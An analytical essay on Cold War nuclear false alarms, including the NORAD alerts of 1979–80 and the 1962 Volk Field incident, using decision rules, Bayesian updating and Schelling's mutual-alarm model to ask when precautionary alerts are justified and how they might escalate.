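Brown wrote of the June alarms, "Nothing irreversible was done." For the bombers this was almost literally true, since the alerts only used some fuel and disrupted the crews' sleep.

Reversibility means how far a step, and its effects on others, can be undone once the warning proves false. In June, officers found it harder to stop a procedure than to shut down aircraft engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had called the data false, only because a conference had opened. A recall order would have brought it back, but it stayed up for several hours, and no account explains why.

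Flying also reduces readiness. A bomber that has taken off on a false alarm has to land, refuel and go through its checks before it can escape again, and its tanker has to do the same. Wohlstetter pointed out that only a small proportion of the bombers of the 1950s could reach Soviet targets from the United States and return without using overseas bases, so they had little fuel to spare. Later bombers had longer ranges, but a force that has just landed after a false alarm is still less able to survive a real attack in the next few hours than one that never took off.

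Commanders can recall the aircraft, but they can't undo what Soviet radar has tracked or what a Soviet officer has already reported to Moscow. Brown knew of this drawback, because he had warned Carter on 7 June that such incidents could weaken "the Soviets perceptions" of American command and control.

If the adversary has raised its own readiness in response, neither side can safely stand down alone. Schelling saw that the side that relaxes first gives the other a good moment to attack, and he wanted both sides to work out a schedule for standing down before they needed one. "Reversible" in Brown's sense therefore means that American orders can reverse the steps, assuming no other country has responded.

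### Volk Field, October 1962

The best test of whether commanders can undo a precautionary step is an incident that a bear caused during the Cuban missile crisis. Sagan found it in declassified documents and described it in *The Limits of Safety*.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and reportedly shot at it. The base sounded its sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. Pilots ran to their F-106 interceptors, which carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and started the engines. According to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, their superiors had told them there would be no practice drills once US forces had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels, so they had no reason to suspect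 a mistake.

A commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the aircraft. The intruder was a black bear, according to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*.

The popular versions all depend on Sagan's research, but there is some independent support. Dan Barry, one of the pilots who waited on the tarmac, told a local newspaper in 2009 that he had almost expected to see incoming missiles.

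In an interview for Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan said there would have been many steps between the runway and all-out nuclear war, but he worried that one pilot, alone in the cockpit, would have had control of a nuclear weapon. These interceptors were meant to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers with nuclear explosions in the air, so a frightened pilot who mistook an American aircraft for a Soviet one could have done enormous damage. Brown's assurance that protective steps fall well short of an attack is convincing for a bomber crew that needs an order from the President, but much less so for a lone pilot who believes the war has already started.

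The commander did reverse the step, using a telephone call and a car. Had he acted a minute or two later, he would have had to persuade pilots already in the air that the alarm was false. He also got confirmation very quickly by phoning the place where the alarm had started.

### How much the officers caught

Brown was confident that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated". In June, he wrote, the right people had recognised the false data within two to three minutes. But SAC had already ordered its crews to start engines within the first two minutes. The officers' judgement prevented further steps but not the engine start, because SAC's rules did not require anyone to exercise judgement before ordering it.

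Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action, but the record was also too short to support that promise for every false alert. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats and correctly dismissed every threat. If the 147 cases were alike and independent, they would statistically rule out a failure rate above about 2% per conference, but not one of 0.5%. The true rate was probably far lower.

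Hart and Goldwater were more cautious than their best-known conclusions suggest. They wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war and that the people in the system had corrected the machines. They also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the data were false. This led them to ask whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, and whether checklists and training left enough room for judgement. They left both questions open. Brown similarly worried that a run of false alarms would lead somebody to ignore a real one.

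Human safeguards against false warnings depend on what people can see and what they already expect. Officers in June 1980 had good reasons for doubt, since their sensors had detected no missiles and the numbers on their screens made no sense. The pilots at Volk Field had only a klaxon to go on, and it sounded during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### When a doubtful warning justifies a step

A simple decision rule shows where the disagreement lies. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *B* the loss that a precautionary step avoids if it is, and *C* the cost of taking the step if the warning is false. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it pays when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

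*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 10,000 in the units used to measure harm. The table shows how likely a real attack has to be before acting is worthwhile.

| Cost of acting on a false warning (*C*) | Act if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% (1 in 10,001) |
| 10 | 0.1% (1 in 1,001) |
| 100 | 1% (1 in 101) |
| 1,000 | 9% (1 in 11) |

Brown was defending responding to warnings that are almost certainly false. SAC should do this if false alarms do almost no harm, but should wait for confirmation if they do a great deal.

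Some invented but reasonable numbers illustrate *p*. Suppose a surprise Soviet attack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and four false warnings a year were serious enough to make SAC alert its crews. About one such warning in 4,000 (0.025%) would then be real. Acting is worthwhile if *C* is below about 2.5, so starting engines is probably justified, but launching aircraft may not be.

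If the officer checks the satellite and radar data and sees nothing, and those sensors would miss a real attack one time in a hundred, the chance that the warning is real falls to about one in 400,000. Acting is then worthwhile only if *C* is below 0.025. A few seconds of checking can therefore matter more than any argument about how much the bombers are worth, which is why SAC's new instructions of 1980 make sense.

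*B* is also smaller than it first appears. If an officer checks for two minutes before sounding the klaxon, the relevant loss is only the additional bombers destroyed because of the delay. That could be most of the force if the missile comes from a submarine, but it might be close to nothing if the missile is land-based.

Most of the dispute is about *C*. Fuel, tired crews and worn engines add little to it. The large item is the chance, *q*, that the step helps to start a war nobody intended, multiplied by the harm that war would do, *W*. *W* can be much bigger than *B*, because *B* is only what a country saves by keeping its bombers in a war that is happening anyway, while *W* is the whole harm of a war that would otherwise not have happened. If *W* is a million on the same scale, a *q* of one in a million adds 1 to *C*, and one in a thousand adds 1,000. Those two values of *q* account for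 the whole range of the table, and nobody can measure *q* well enough to choose between them.

Brown's assurances covered American decisions, but *q* also depends on Soviet ones. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction through the Soviet warning system. One official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets' safeguards were as good as America's.

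### Did critics exaggerate the danger?

After reviewing the senators' report, Huessy concluded that claims of a near miss were "greatly exaggerated". His best evidence is that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference, and that in nearly forty years of seminars he had met no one who knew of a president being asked to consider using nuclear weapons on a warning. He also relies on the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. His claim that no "threat conference" has ever taken place is too strong, since the senators listed four, but he probably means one that included the President.

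GAO was more alarmed. It claimed in a 1981 report that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and its officials testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The 1981 report is mostly about managing computers, and the phrase appears in its summary with no explanation of what the crisis would have been. Huessy's view of June 1980 is more convincing, because nobody with the authority to launch a weapon came close to doing so.

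But his evidence concerns how close a false alarm comes to a launch order, which is only part of *C*. It includes little on nuclear-armed interceptors or how another country might react to American aircraft taking off.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan counters the official optimism by arguing that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened at lucky moments. If a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis with Moscow, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers "or worse". Brown's memorandum of 13 June allows a rough estimate of how often a false alarm would coincide with a test. He put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. If the tests were spread evenly and a false alarm lasted half an hour, about one alarm in 300 would coincide with a test. With two or three computer faults a year, the chance of at least one coincidence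 over a decade would be about 8%, which is small but not negligible. However, most test launches headed in harmless directions.

Political tension is the more serious possibility, because a crisis can last for weeks and affect every alarm during that time. Sagan also argues that defence officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape, and so avoided asking whether they had designed the system badly. This is a little unfair to Brown, who warned Carter in July that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. Brown concluded that the United States should rely on its people, but Sagan argues that people behave differently when they expect a war.

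Under the decision rule, his argument has an awkward consequence for commanders. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, which is a reason to act sooner, but it also makes an overreaction by the other side more likely, which is a reason to wait. If tension multiplies the chance of an attack by ten and the chance of an overreaction by a hundred, commanders should demand better evidence during a crisis than in quiet times. The pilots at Volk Field had learned to accept weaker evidence during a crisis.

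## What an adversary can see of an alert, and what it may conclude

The risk that a protective step helps start a war depends mostly on the other side. However alarming the step looks in hindsight, it can do harm abroad only if it leaves a trace that foreigners could detect, someone notices and reports that trace, and whoever gets the report reads it as a sign of attack rather than a drill or a mistake.

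Official papers on the 1979 and 1980 false alarms describe the precautionary steps in enough detail to judge how visible they were, but it is unknown whether Soviet intelligence noticed them before the press reported them. Soviet leaders' later complaints don't answer this, because by then they could read about the alarms in American newspapers.

### How visible each step was

No Soviet intelligence report from those days seems to have become public, so any ranking of the steps by visibility has to be based on the observable signs each step produced and how long it lasted. The table lists the least visible steps first.

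| Step | What it gave off | How long it lasted | Who could have picked it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber and tanker crews board (June 1980) | Klaxon, people and vehicles on the flight line | 31 minutes on 3 June, about 15 on 6 June | Someone near the fence, or a satellite overhead at the right moment |
| Crews start engines (June 1980) | Noise, heat, smoke | Probably two minutes at most on 3 June | The same |
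| President's command aircraft taxis (3 June 1980) | A Boeing 747 moving into position just outside Washington | Unknown, probably minutes | Anyone with a view of the base |
| Ten interceptors fly (November 1979) | Radio calls between pilots and controllers | A few minutes | Radio listeners |
| Command aircraft fly (November 1979 and 3 June 1980) | Radio traffic, a large aircraft on radar | Several hours for the Pacific Command's aircraft | Radio listeners and ships offshore |

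The two steps at SAC's bases happened behind fences, and on 3 June in the middle of the night. Crews also practised them often. Timing would have been the best clue, because engines starting at every base in the same minute would look less like a drill than engines starting at one. To spot that, an observer needed people at several bases or a way to intercept the order.

Aircraft in flight were much easier to follow. The Soviet Union had a large listening station at Lourdes in Cuba and sent ships with listening equipment to the American coasts. The ten fighters, some American and some Canadian, took off from three bases, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, a news agency report from June 1980. A command aircraft talks to distant forces by radio, and the Pacific Command's stayed up for hours. But SAC kept its own command post in the air around the clock in those years, so one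 more may not have looked unusual, though the President's aircraft would have.

Unfortunately, the most visible steps were also the least justified. Starting engines saved the bombers meaningful time and was hard to see from abroad. The Pacific Command's flight achieved almost nothing, since NORAD had already called the data false.

Newspapers were slower than any of these channels but more dependable. Stories about the November alarm appeared within two days, and *The Washington Post* reported the 3 June alarm on 6 June, the day the chip failed again. The National Security Archive counts the US nuclear alert of October 1973 among the Air Force's "dubious secrets" because the Air Force classified it decades later, when it was already well known.

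Press reports could also mislead a Soviet analyst. NZPA-Reuter reported that 852 bombers had prepared for take-off in June, about twice as many as SAC owned, and that each alert lasted three minutes, far less than the actual length.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is something a government says or does to tell others something, such as a diplomatic note, a threat or a promise of peace. Both sides understand what it means, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour, such as quietly moving blood supplies to field hospitals, that observers take as evidence because it seems tied to what a government can do or means to do, which makes it hard to fake.

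Precautionary steps are indices in Jervis's vocabulary, because nobody sends them as messages. An officer who starts a bomber's engines is not trying to tell Moscow anything, and Moscow might pay attention for that reason. A government about to attack would expect retaliation, so it would want its bombers and its President's command aircraft off the ground first. When an adversary reads a protective action as evidence of hostile intent, the action becomes an unintended signal, though it is still an index.

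This makes it hard for the side that had a false alarm to reassure its adversary. Its behaviour has given the adversary an index, and afterwards it can offer only a signal, an assurance that it meant no harm. The adversary knows that a government planning an attack would offer the same assurance. Jervis also saw that governments can stage indices once they know what the other side watches, so an adversary has some reason to distrust reassuring behaviour as well as reassuring words.

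How alarming an index looks also depends on what the observer's own forces do. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig 2025) reports that the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on ground alert or fly patrols with nuclear weapons. Specialist troops kept the bombs in storage and would have loaded them only after an order to use them. A Soviet officer who judged by his own air force would have found armed bombers with their engines running very ominous. He was probably less alarmed than that, because SAC had been doing this for over twenty years. An American who learned that even one Soviet bomber was armed on a runway could not have put it down to routine.

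### How far an alert should move a suspicion

Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks that if the United States is preparing an attack, there is a 90% chance that he will see its forces go on alert. If it is not, there is still a 1% chance, because of drills, faults and nervous commanders. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is general. If his suspicion beforehand was *p*, Bayes' rule gives his suspicion after seeing an alert as

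0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

In quiet times, an adversary might put the chance that the other side is preparing an attack at 1 in 10,000. If 90% of real preparations and 1% of other occasions show an alert, a million such occasions would produce 90 alerts with an attack in preparation and about 9,999 without. So about 0.9% of alerts would accompany a real preparation.

In a bad crisis, an adversary might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 20 before seeing any alert. Out of 2,000 such occasions, 100 would be real attacks. An alert would be visible in 90 of those and in 19 of the 1,900 harmless ones. After seeing an alert, the adversary would therefore put the chance of an attack at 90 in 109, or about 83%. The same alert would lead it to a lower figure if its starting estimate were lower.

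| Suspicion before the alert | After it, if harmless alerts have a 1% chance | After it, if harmless alerts have a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.045% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 19% |

The last column matters because harmless alerts are more common in a crisis, when commanders take more precautions. An analyst who remembers this should raise his estimate of harmless alerts along with his suspicion, and his 83% might fall to 19%. However, a frightened analyst can't be relied on to remember it.

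He could also mistakenly count one fact twice. On 3 June bomber crews started engines and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off. If he treated these as independent evidence, each as strong as in the example, his suspicion would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 45%. But a single faulty chip caused both, so the second should have added very little.

In quiet times, Soviet officers probably started with little suspicion. Podvig explains that they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or conventional fighting, which made it easier for them to dismiss an alarm when no crisis was under way. That began to change soon after the American false alarms. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, that the National Security Archive (2018) published. By 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared that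 the West would use a NATO exercise as cover for a first strike.

An intelligence service with those orders watches more closely and starts out more suspicious, so the steps taken in 1979 would probably have been more alarming in 1983. Regular drills make each engine start weaker evidence of an attack, but they are less reassuring when the adversary suspects that they are cover for a real one.

### Alerts with no visible cause

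On 15 March 1980, SAC changed its readiness and the President's command aircraft began to move because Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. A Soviet listener who had detected any of this could have learned the reason from his own navy. He would also have known to expect the activity to stop once the missiles came down.

The false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 reflected no event outside NORAD's own equipment, so to Moscow, American forces would have appeared to raise their readiness for no reason. Even NORAD's commander was still unsure four months after the November alarm whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, according to the National Security Archive.

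In the worked example, the 1% covers every harmless explanation the analyst can think of. Just after his own side's missile test, he might put the chance of a harmless alert at 50% instead, and a suspicion of 1 in 20 would then rise only to about 9%. Without a test to explain the alert, the 1% applies and the same suspicion rises to 83%.

A Soviet officer worried by American aircraft would also have had trouble checking whether missiles were on their way. During the 1970s the Soviet Union lacked the early-warning satellites and forward radars that the Americans relied on, and it did not formally accept its satellite system for service until December 1982. SAC's officers could see from their own satellite data that no missiles were flying. Without an equally good second source, the Soviet officer would have found it harder to hold off on raising his own side's readiness.

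### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

On 13 November 1979, four days after the alarm, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Leonid Brezhnev to Carter. Some later accounts give the date as the 14th, but Vance (1979) told Carter in his evening report on the 13th that Dobrynin had come that day.

Brezhnev accepted that the alarm was an error and called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He asked what kind of mechanism allowed such a thing. He was most bothered by a report that nobody had told the President or the Defense Secretary, which meant the world could reach the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing. He wanted errors ruled out completely and pointed out that, whatever the computer had done, people had made the decisions that followed.

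Brezhnev's account was fairly accurate. The President had not heard about the alarm while it was going on, and NORAD's briefers later had to explain why to Senator Hart. Brezhnev was wrong that no responsible official knew, since the Pentagon had convened a Threat Assessment Conference. He mentioned forces going on alert, but not the fighters or the command aircraft.

Carter's officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, argued that it was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". The Soviet news agency TASS had just published comments that followed the same line, NATO was about to decide on new missiles in Europe, and Odom expected Soviet agents to try to get anti-nuclear groups onto the streets. He wanted a sharp reply. Defense Department officials found another draft of the reply much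 too soft and were trying to toughen it.

By Odom's account, Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need for a reply. He thought the two governments were already exchanging enough protests, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside this. In a State Department (1979) memorandum of 16 November, Shulman asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn that a similar Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He did not think it very sensible to look for hidden political purposes, and he called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff". His own draft would have told Moscow that its concern was understandable, that press accounts were incomplete, and that American safeguards had worked.

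The United States sent the harsher version of its reply to Brezhnev's message, partly because Vance had approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a State Department official read it to a Soviet diplomat, a much lower-level channel than Brezhnev had used. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered on 19 December that they had not wanted a polemic and that their concern had been natural.

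Odom had reason to suspect propaganda. According to the State Department's *TNF* (1979), the cable that briefed NATO, the department shared his suspicion and the Dutch defence ministry was already expecting a question in parliament. But a government can exploit something that also worries it, and the private message came two days before the TASS comments that Odom attached. Shulman's question about what an ordinary official would think on seeing the same behaviour from the other side was the better guide. Answering it honestly would have led Washington to explain to Moscow what had taken off and why.

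The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the alert on 9 November. Brezhnev's message contains only what had been in the newspapers, but he was unlikely to reveal what Soviet listening posts had heard. Either way, he was reacting to an alarm that he knew was false and over, so his message is poor evidence of what a Soviet duty officer would have thought during it.

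### The Soviet response in June 1980

After the alarm of 3 June, TASS exaggerated the danger, saying that for several minutes the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" and that missiles might have been flying towards the Soviet Union a few minutes later.

In private the response seems to have been milder than American officials expected. A State Department memorandum of 10 June warned that any Soviet complaint might be sharper than the last one because of the invasion of Afghanistan. Instead, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked about them when he met Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie. Muskie told him that there was no danger of war because human judgement stood between a false signal and any action. That was true of American decisions, but Dobrynin might reasonably have wondered whether the same could be said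 of a Soviet officer watching SAC crews start their engines.

### A secret alert in October 1969

The closest thing to a test of what Moscow noticed came ten years earlier, from 13 to 30 October 1969, when President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of US nuclear forces around the world. Unlike a precautionary alert, this was a show of force that he wanted the Soviets to see. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the order to SAC, called for actions that the Soviets could discern but would not find threatening. SAC had to stop all training flights and put as many bombers as possible back on ground alert.

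*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes how other commands kept radio silence, sent more missile submarines to sea and moved warships into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. In the last days of the alert, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska. The Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that American officials thought the Soviets were sure to notice.

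Two weeks into the 1969 US alert, US intelligence had found very little sign of a Soviet or Chinese reaction. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) listed only a few unusual Soviet and Chinese military moves and linked only one of them clearly to the alert, though even that one might have been a response to a particular exercise or to tension in the Middle East. Two Soviet missile ships had turned back from a visit to Egypt and met other Soviet ships off Somalia, but American warships were heading for the same waters, and Somalia had just had a coup. There was no general Soviet alert, and Soviet media and diplomats had not mentioned the American one.

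The CIA could see only how the Soviets reacted, so it could not tell whether analysts in Moscow had noticed everything and dismissed it as an exercise or had noticed nothing. Its memorandum is also dated 27 October, and the armed flights over Alaska, the most dramatic step, began late on the 26th, so the CIA had hardly any time to see a response to them.

Even the commanders who ran Nixon's alert did not know what it was for. Burr and Kimball think he was trying to scare Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to compromise. They cite a diary entry in which Nixon's chief of staff recorded Henry Kissinger describing "signal-type activity" meant to jar the Soviets. The entry is good evidence because Kissinger was speaking while the alert was under way. But the State Department's historians found no definitive explanation in the documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose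 of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Soviet analysts had a few intercepts rather than the files, so they had little chance of working out Nixon's purpose.

Kissinger also seems to have misjudged the Soviet response. When Dobrynin asked to see Nixon during the alert, Kissinger hoped for a breakthrough on Vietnam. The CIA found no sign of the alert in Soviet diplomacy ten days later.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that Nixon's 1969 alert was ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds". They also found that commanders carried out some of his orders only in part and others with extra vigour, depending on what suited their own organisations. An alert is therefore an unreliable guide to what a president intends. Some of what Moscow could observe in 1969 reflected the habits of American commanders, and on 3 June 1980 the Pacific Command launched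 an aircraft under standing orders, without a request from any national leader.

The 1969 alert lasted more than two weeks and was meant to be noticed in Moscow, yet it produced almost no visible change in Soviet behaviour. On that evidence, the Soviets probably either missed the two minutes of running engines in June 1980 or noticed and dismissed them. The comparison is imperfect because Nixon's measures built up slowly and the Pentagon had chosen them so as not to frighten anyone, whereas SAC's klaxons went off everywhere at once.

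### Aircraft on public maps

In 1980, only an intelligence service could follow a command aircraft. Many military aircraft now broadcast their identity and position. Volunteers pick up these broadcasts with cheap receivers, and some websites publish the tracks without removing military flights. Hobbyists follow the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 that fills the role of the President's 1979 command aircraft, and the Navy's E-6B, which can relay orders to nuclear forces.

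When President Trump announced in October 2020 that he had Covid, people spotted E-6Bs near the American coasts, and some took the flights as a warning to adversaries. US Strategic Command said that it had planned the flights beforehand and that the timing was a coincidence. E-6Bs fly all the time, as anyone who had followed them for a few months would have known.

Public tracking makes a flight far more likely to be noticed, but it also gives every observer a record of ordinary flights to compare it with, which raises the estimated chance that any one flight is harmless. Crews can switch off the broadcast in a real emergency, so the public maps show routine flights better than alerts, where the record would matter most.

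### Take-off in Russia's nuclear doctrine

In November 2024, Russia added a clause to its nuclear doctrine that lists reliable information about a "massive launch (take-off)" of air and space attack weapons among the conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons. Read alone, this part of the clause suggests that a large American precautionary launch could meet the condition.

The full clause is narrower. It covers strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic weapons and other aircraft, and it requires that they cross Russia's border. Even if the conditions are met, the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The ten fighters over North America in 1979 would not have met the conditions because there were too few of them and they were not crossing Russia's border. A command aircraft carries no weapons. Even a large bomber force circling over Canada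 to escape a suspected attack would not have crossed the border.

Podvig reads the doctrine as clearly allowing Russia to launch based on warning data alone. But he says Moscow may have worded it mainly to make an attacker less certain, and he suspects that the basic Soviet practice of waiting for confirmation survives. That seems right for aircraft in particular, because a government that requires them to cross its border first has given itself time to wait.

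Bombers from the American Midwest need hours to reach Russia, but fighters based in Poland or the Baltic states can reach the border within minutes. If those fighters took off together to escape a suspected missile strike, a Russian officer would see a mass take-off that met every condition except crossing the border, and would have to guess whether the fighters were about to cross it.

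## How one side's alert can raise the other's

An officer who takes the other side's alert seriously will probably protect his own forces, as SAC's duty controller did in June 1980, rather than fire anything. If the first side notices, its officers have real enemy activity to worry about instead of false numbers on a screen, and they may take further precautions. In a mutual alert like this, each side raises its readiness in response to the other's rise. A false warning could start a mutual alert, which could continue after officers had dismissed the warning.

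Politicians saw the problem soon after SAC put its bombers on ground alert. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the idea of nuclear stability, describes how it came up in both Washington and Moscow in April 1958. When General Power explained SAC's fail-safe procedure to the National Security Council, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets, unsure what the flights meant, might attack first. In Moscow, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko described a scenario in which Soviet bombers took off while American ones were in the air by mistake. The two fleets would meet over the Arctic, and each would take the other for an attack. Gromyko had a propaganda motive, since he was exploiting an American news report that embarrassed SAC, but Dulles was speaking in a closed meeting and had no such motive.

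### Schelling's burglar

Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in London that spring. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may shoot for the same reason.

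In Schelling's first model, such fears did not build on each other as he had expected. The model has two players who compare the expected values of waiting and attacking. Peace is worth 1 to each, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being surprised −0.5. Each player also has some chance of attacking against his own better judgement. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50%. Below that, a player's worry about the other's worry adds nothing to the initial danger.

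To model a gradual build-up, Schelling had to assume that people react instead of deciding. A nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, which frightens the burglar more, and so on. In the military version, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, which increase the chance of a mistaken "retaliation". If one side increases its sensitivity, the other faces a greater risk of being attacked by mistake and may increase its own. Schelling showed that the two sides settle down only if the product of their responses is less than 1. Wilson traces the mathematics to the Keynesian economics Schelling learned as a student, in which economists asked whether a change in national income would die away or keep growing.

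The nervous model describes military organisations better than the calculating one, because their procedures are largely reactions written in advance. In June 1980, SAC's duty controller followed a procedure that let him alert the crews on ambiguous data without waiting for a conference. He didn't weigh the value of peace against the value of striking first.

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on "the dynamics of mutual alarm". In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken extended the idea to warning systems. American and Soviet sensors monitored each other's forces, so the two warning systems were coupled, and an alert on one side fed into the other side's warning.

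### A simple model

Schelling's equations concern the chance of a mistaken attack. The same arithmetic can describe readiness, but less precisely, because nobody knows how many "steps" a bomber crew adds by starting its engines.

Suppose a false warning makes the United States raise its readiness by one step. The Soviet Union answers each American step with *b* steps, and the United States answers each Soviet step with *a* steps. The Soviets therefore go up by *b*, the Americans go up by a further *ab*, the Soviets answer that, and so on. The total American rise is

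1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + (*ab*)³ + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

as long as *ab* is below 1. The total Soviet rise is *b* / (1 − *ab*). If *ab* is 1 or more, each round is at least as big as the last one and the sum has no limit. Real forces would reach their highest readiness and stay there, waiting for somebody to attack or stand down.

| American answer to one Soviet step (*a*) | Soviet answer to one American step (*b*) | Total American rise | Total Soviet rise |
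|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

The danger rises faster as both sides respond more strongly. Raising both sides' responses from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the American total by four, and a further increase to 0.95 almost doubles it again. One side can overreact without disaster if the other is calm enough. If either side does not respond, the sequence ends after a single exchange.

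This simple version probably exaggerates how easily a chain of alerts would develop. It assumes that each side notices every step, and the Soviets may well have noticed none of the American steps in June 1980. It also ignores the time each exchange takes, since people must detect the activity, report it, decide what to do and carry out the order. Even at 0.9 on both sides, the American total is only about 2.5 after two full exchanges. SAC's engines probably ran for two minutes at most on 3 June, so that step was over before the Soviets could have responded.

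The model also leaves out foresight. Wilson points out that each side in Schelling's version adjusts only to what the other is doing now. A leader who foresaw that his own precaution would frighten the other side might hold back.

But de-escalation is harder than the model implies. In the formula, if the Americans withdraw their step, everything that followed from it disappears too. Real governments are slower to lower an alert than to raise one because, as Schelling argued, the side that stands down first is exposed.

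### What strengthens or weakens the reaction

Tension raises both *a* and *b*, because a frightened analyst may be convinced by an alert that would hardly affect a calm one. The total rise in alert depends on the product of *a* and *b*, so a crisis that raised both from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it from one and a third steps to more than five.

Short flight times and vulnerable forces have a similar effect, because they make waiting riskier. Around 1980, new radars and satellites gave the Soviet Union 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American missile attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. But the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe that could reach hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in about eight minutes. Soviet leaders were also poorly placed to make quick decisions, since Brezhnev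 died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill.

In the early 1980s, US bombers sometimes flew over the North Pole towards the Soviet Union and turned away just before the border, to keep Soviet commanders off guard. This made things worse by encouraging Soviet forces to react strongly to aircraft.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who criticised the plan to fire missiles while under attack, gave a related reason in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). A government that plans to launch within minutes has to take early signs of danger more seriously than one that plans to wait until warheads explode.

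Survivable forces lower both numbers, since a government whose weapons are safe can wait. Schelling concluded from this that a country can benefit from improving its opponent's warning system if that system is poor.

One side's precaution can sometimes calm the other. In Schelling's model, when one side becomes harder to surprise, the other gains less by shooting early and may accept a less sensitive warning system. Bombers that have already left their bases might have this effect on a thoughtful adversary, but only if he believes they took off to survive.

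### October 1973: an alert with no answer

The American alert of October 1973 drew almost no reaction from the Soviet Union. On 24 October, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own if the Americans would not act. With Nixon reportedly indisposed, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called senior officials together, and US forces moved to DEFCON 3. As far as historians know, the Soviet Union neither sent the troops nor put its nuclear forces on alert in reply.

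Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, attributes the danger more to bad crisis management than to Soviet aggression. In his account, Andropov and perhaps other leaders quietly restrained an exhausted Brezhnev, who was mixing sleeping pills with alcohol. The main evidence is a letter Andropov wrote five days after the alert, warning Brezhnev that the Americans and the Egyptian president were deliberately overworking him. The letter is good evidence of Brezhnev's condition and of how his colleagues handled him, but it doesn't show what anyone did on the night of the alert.

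Moscow also had an explanation for the American move, because Brezhnev's letter had provoked it. A Soviet officer who detected aircraft taking off because of a computer's false warning would have had none. The 1973 case suggests that *b* could be close to zero even at a very tense moment, when the Soviets could recognise the alert as a reply to their own action.

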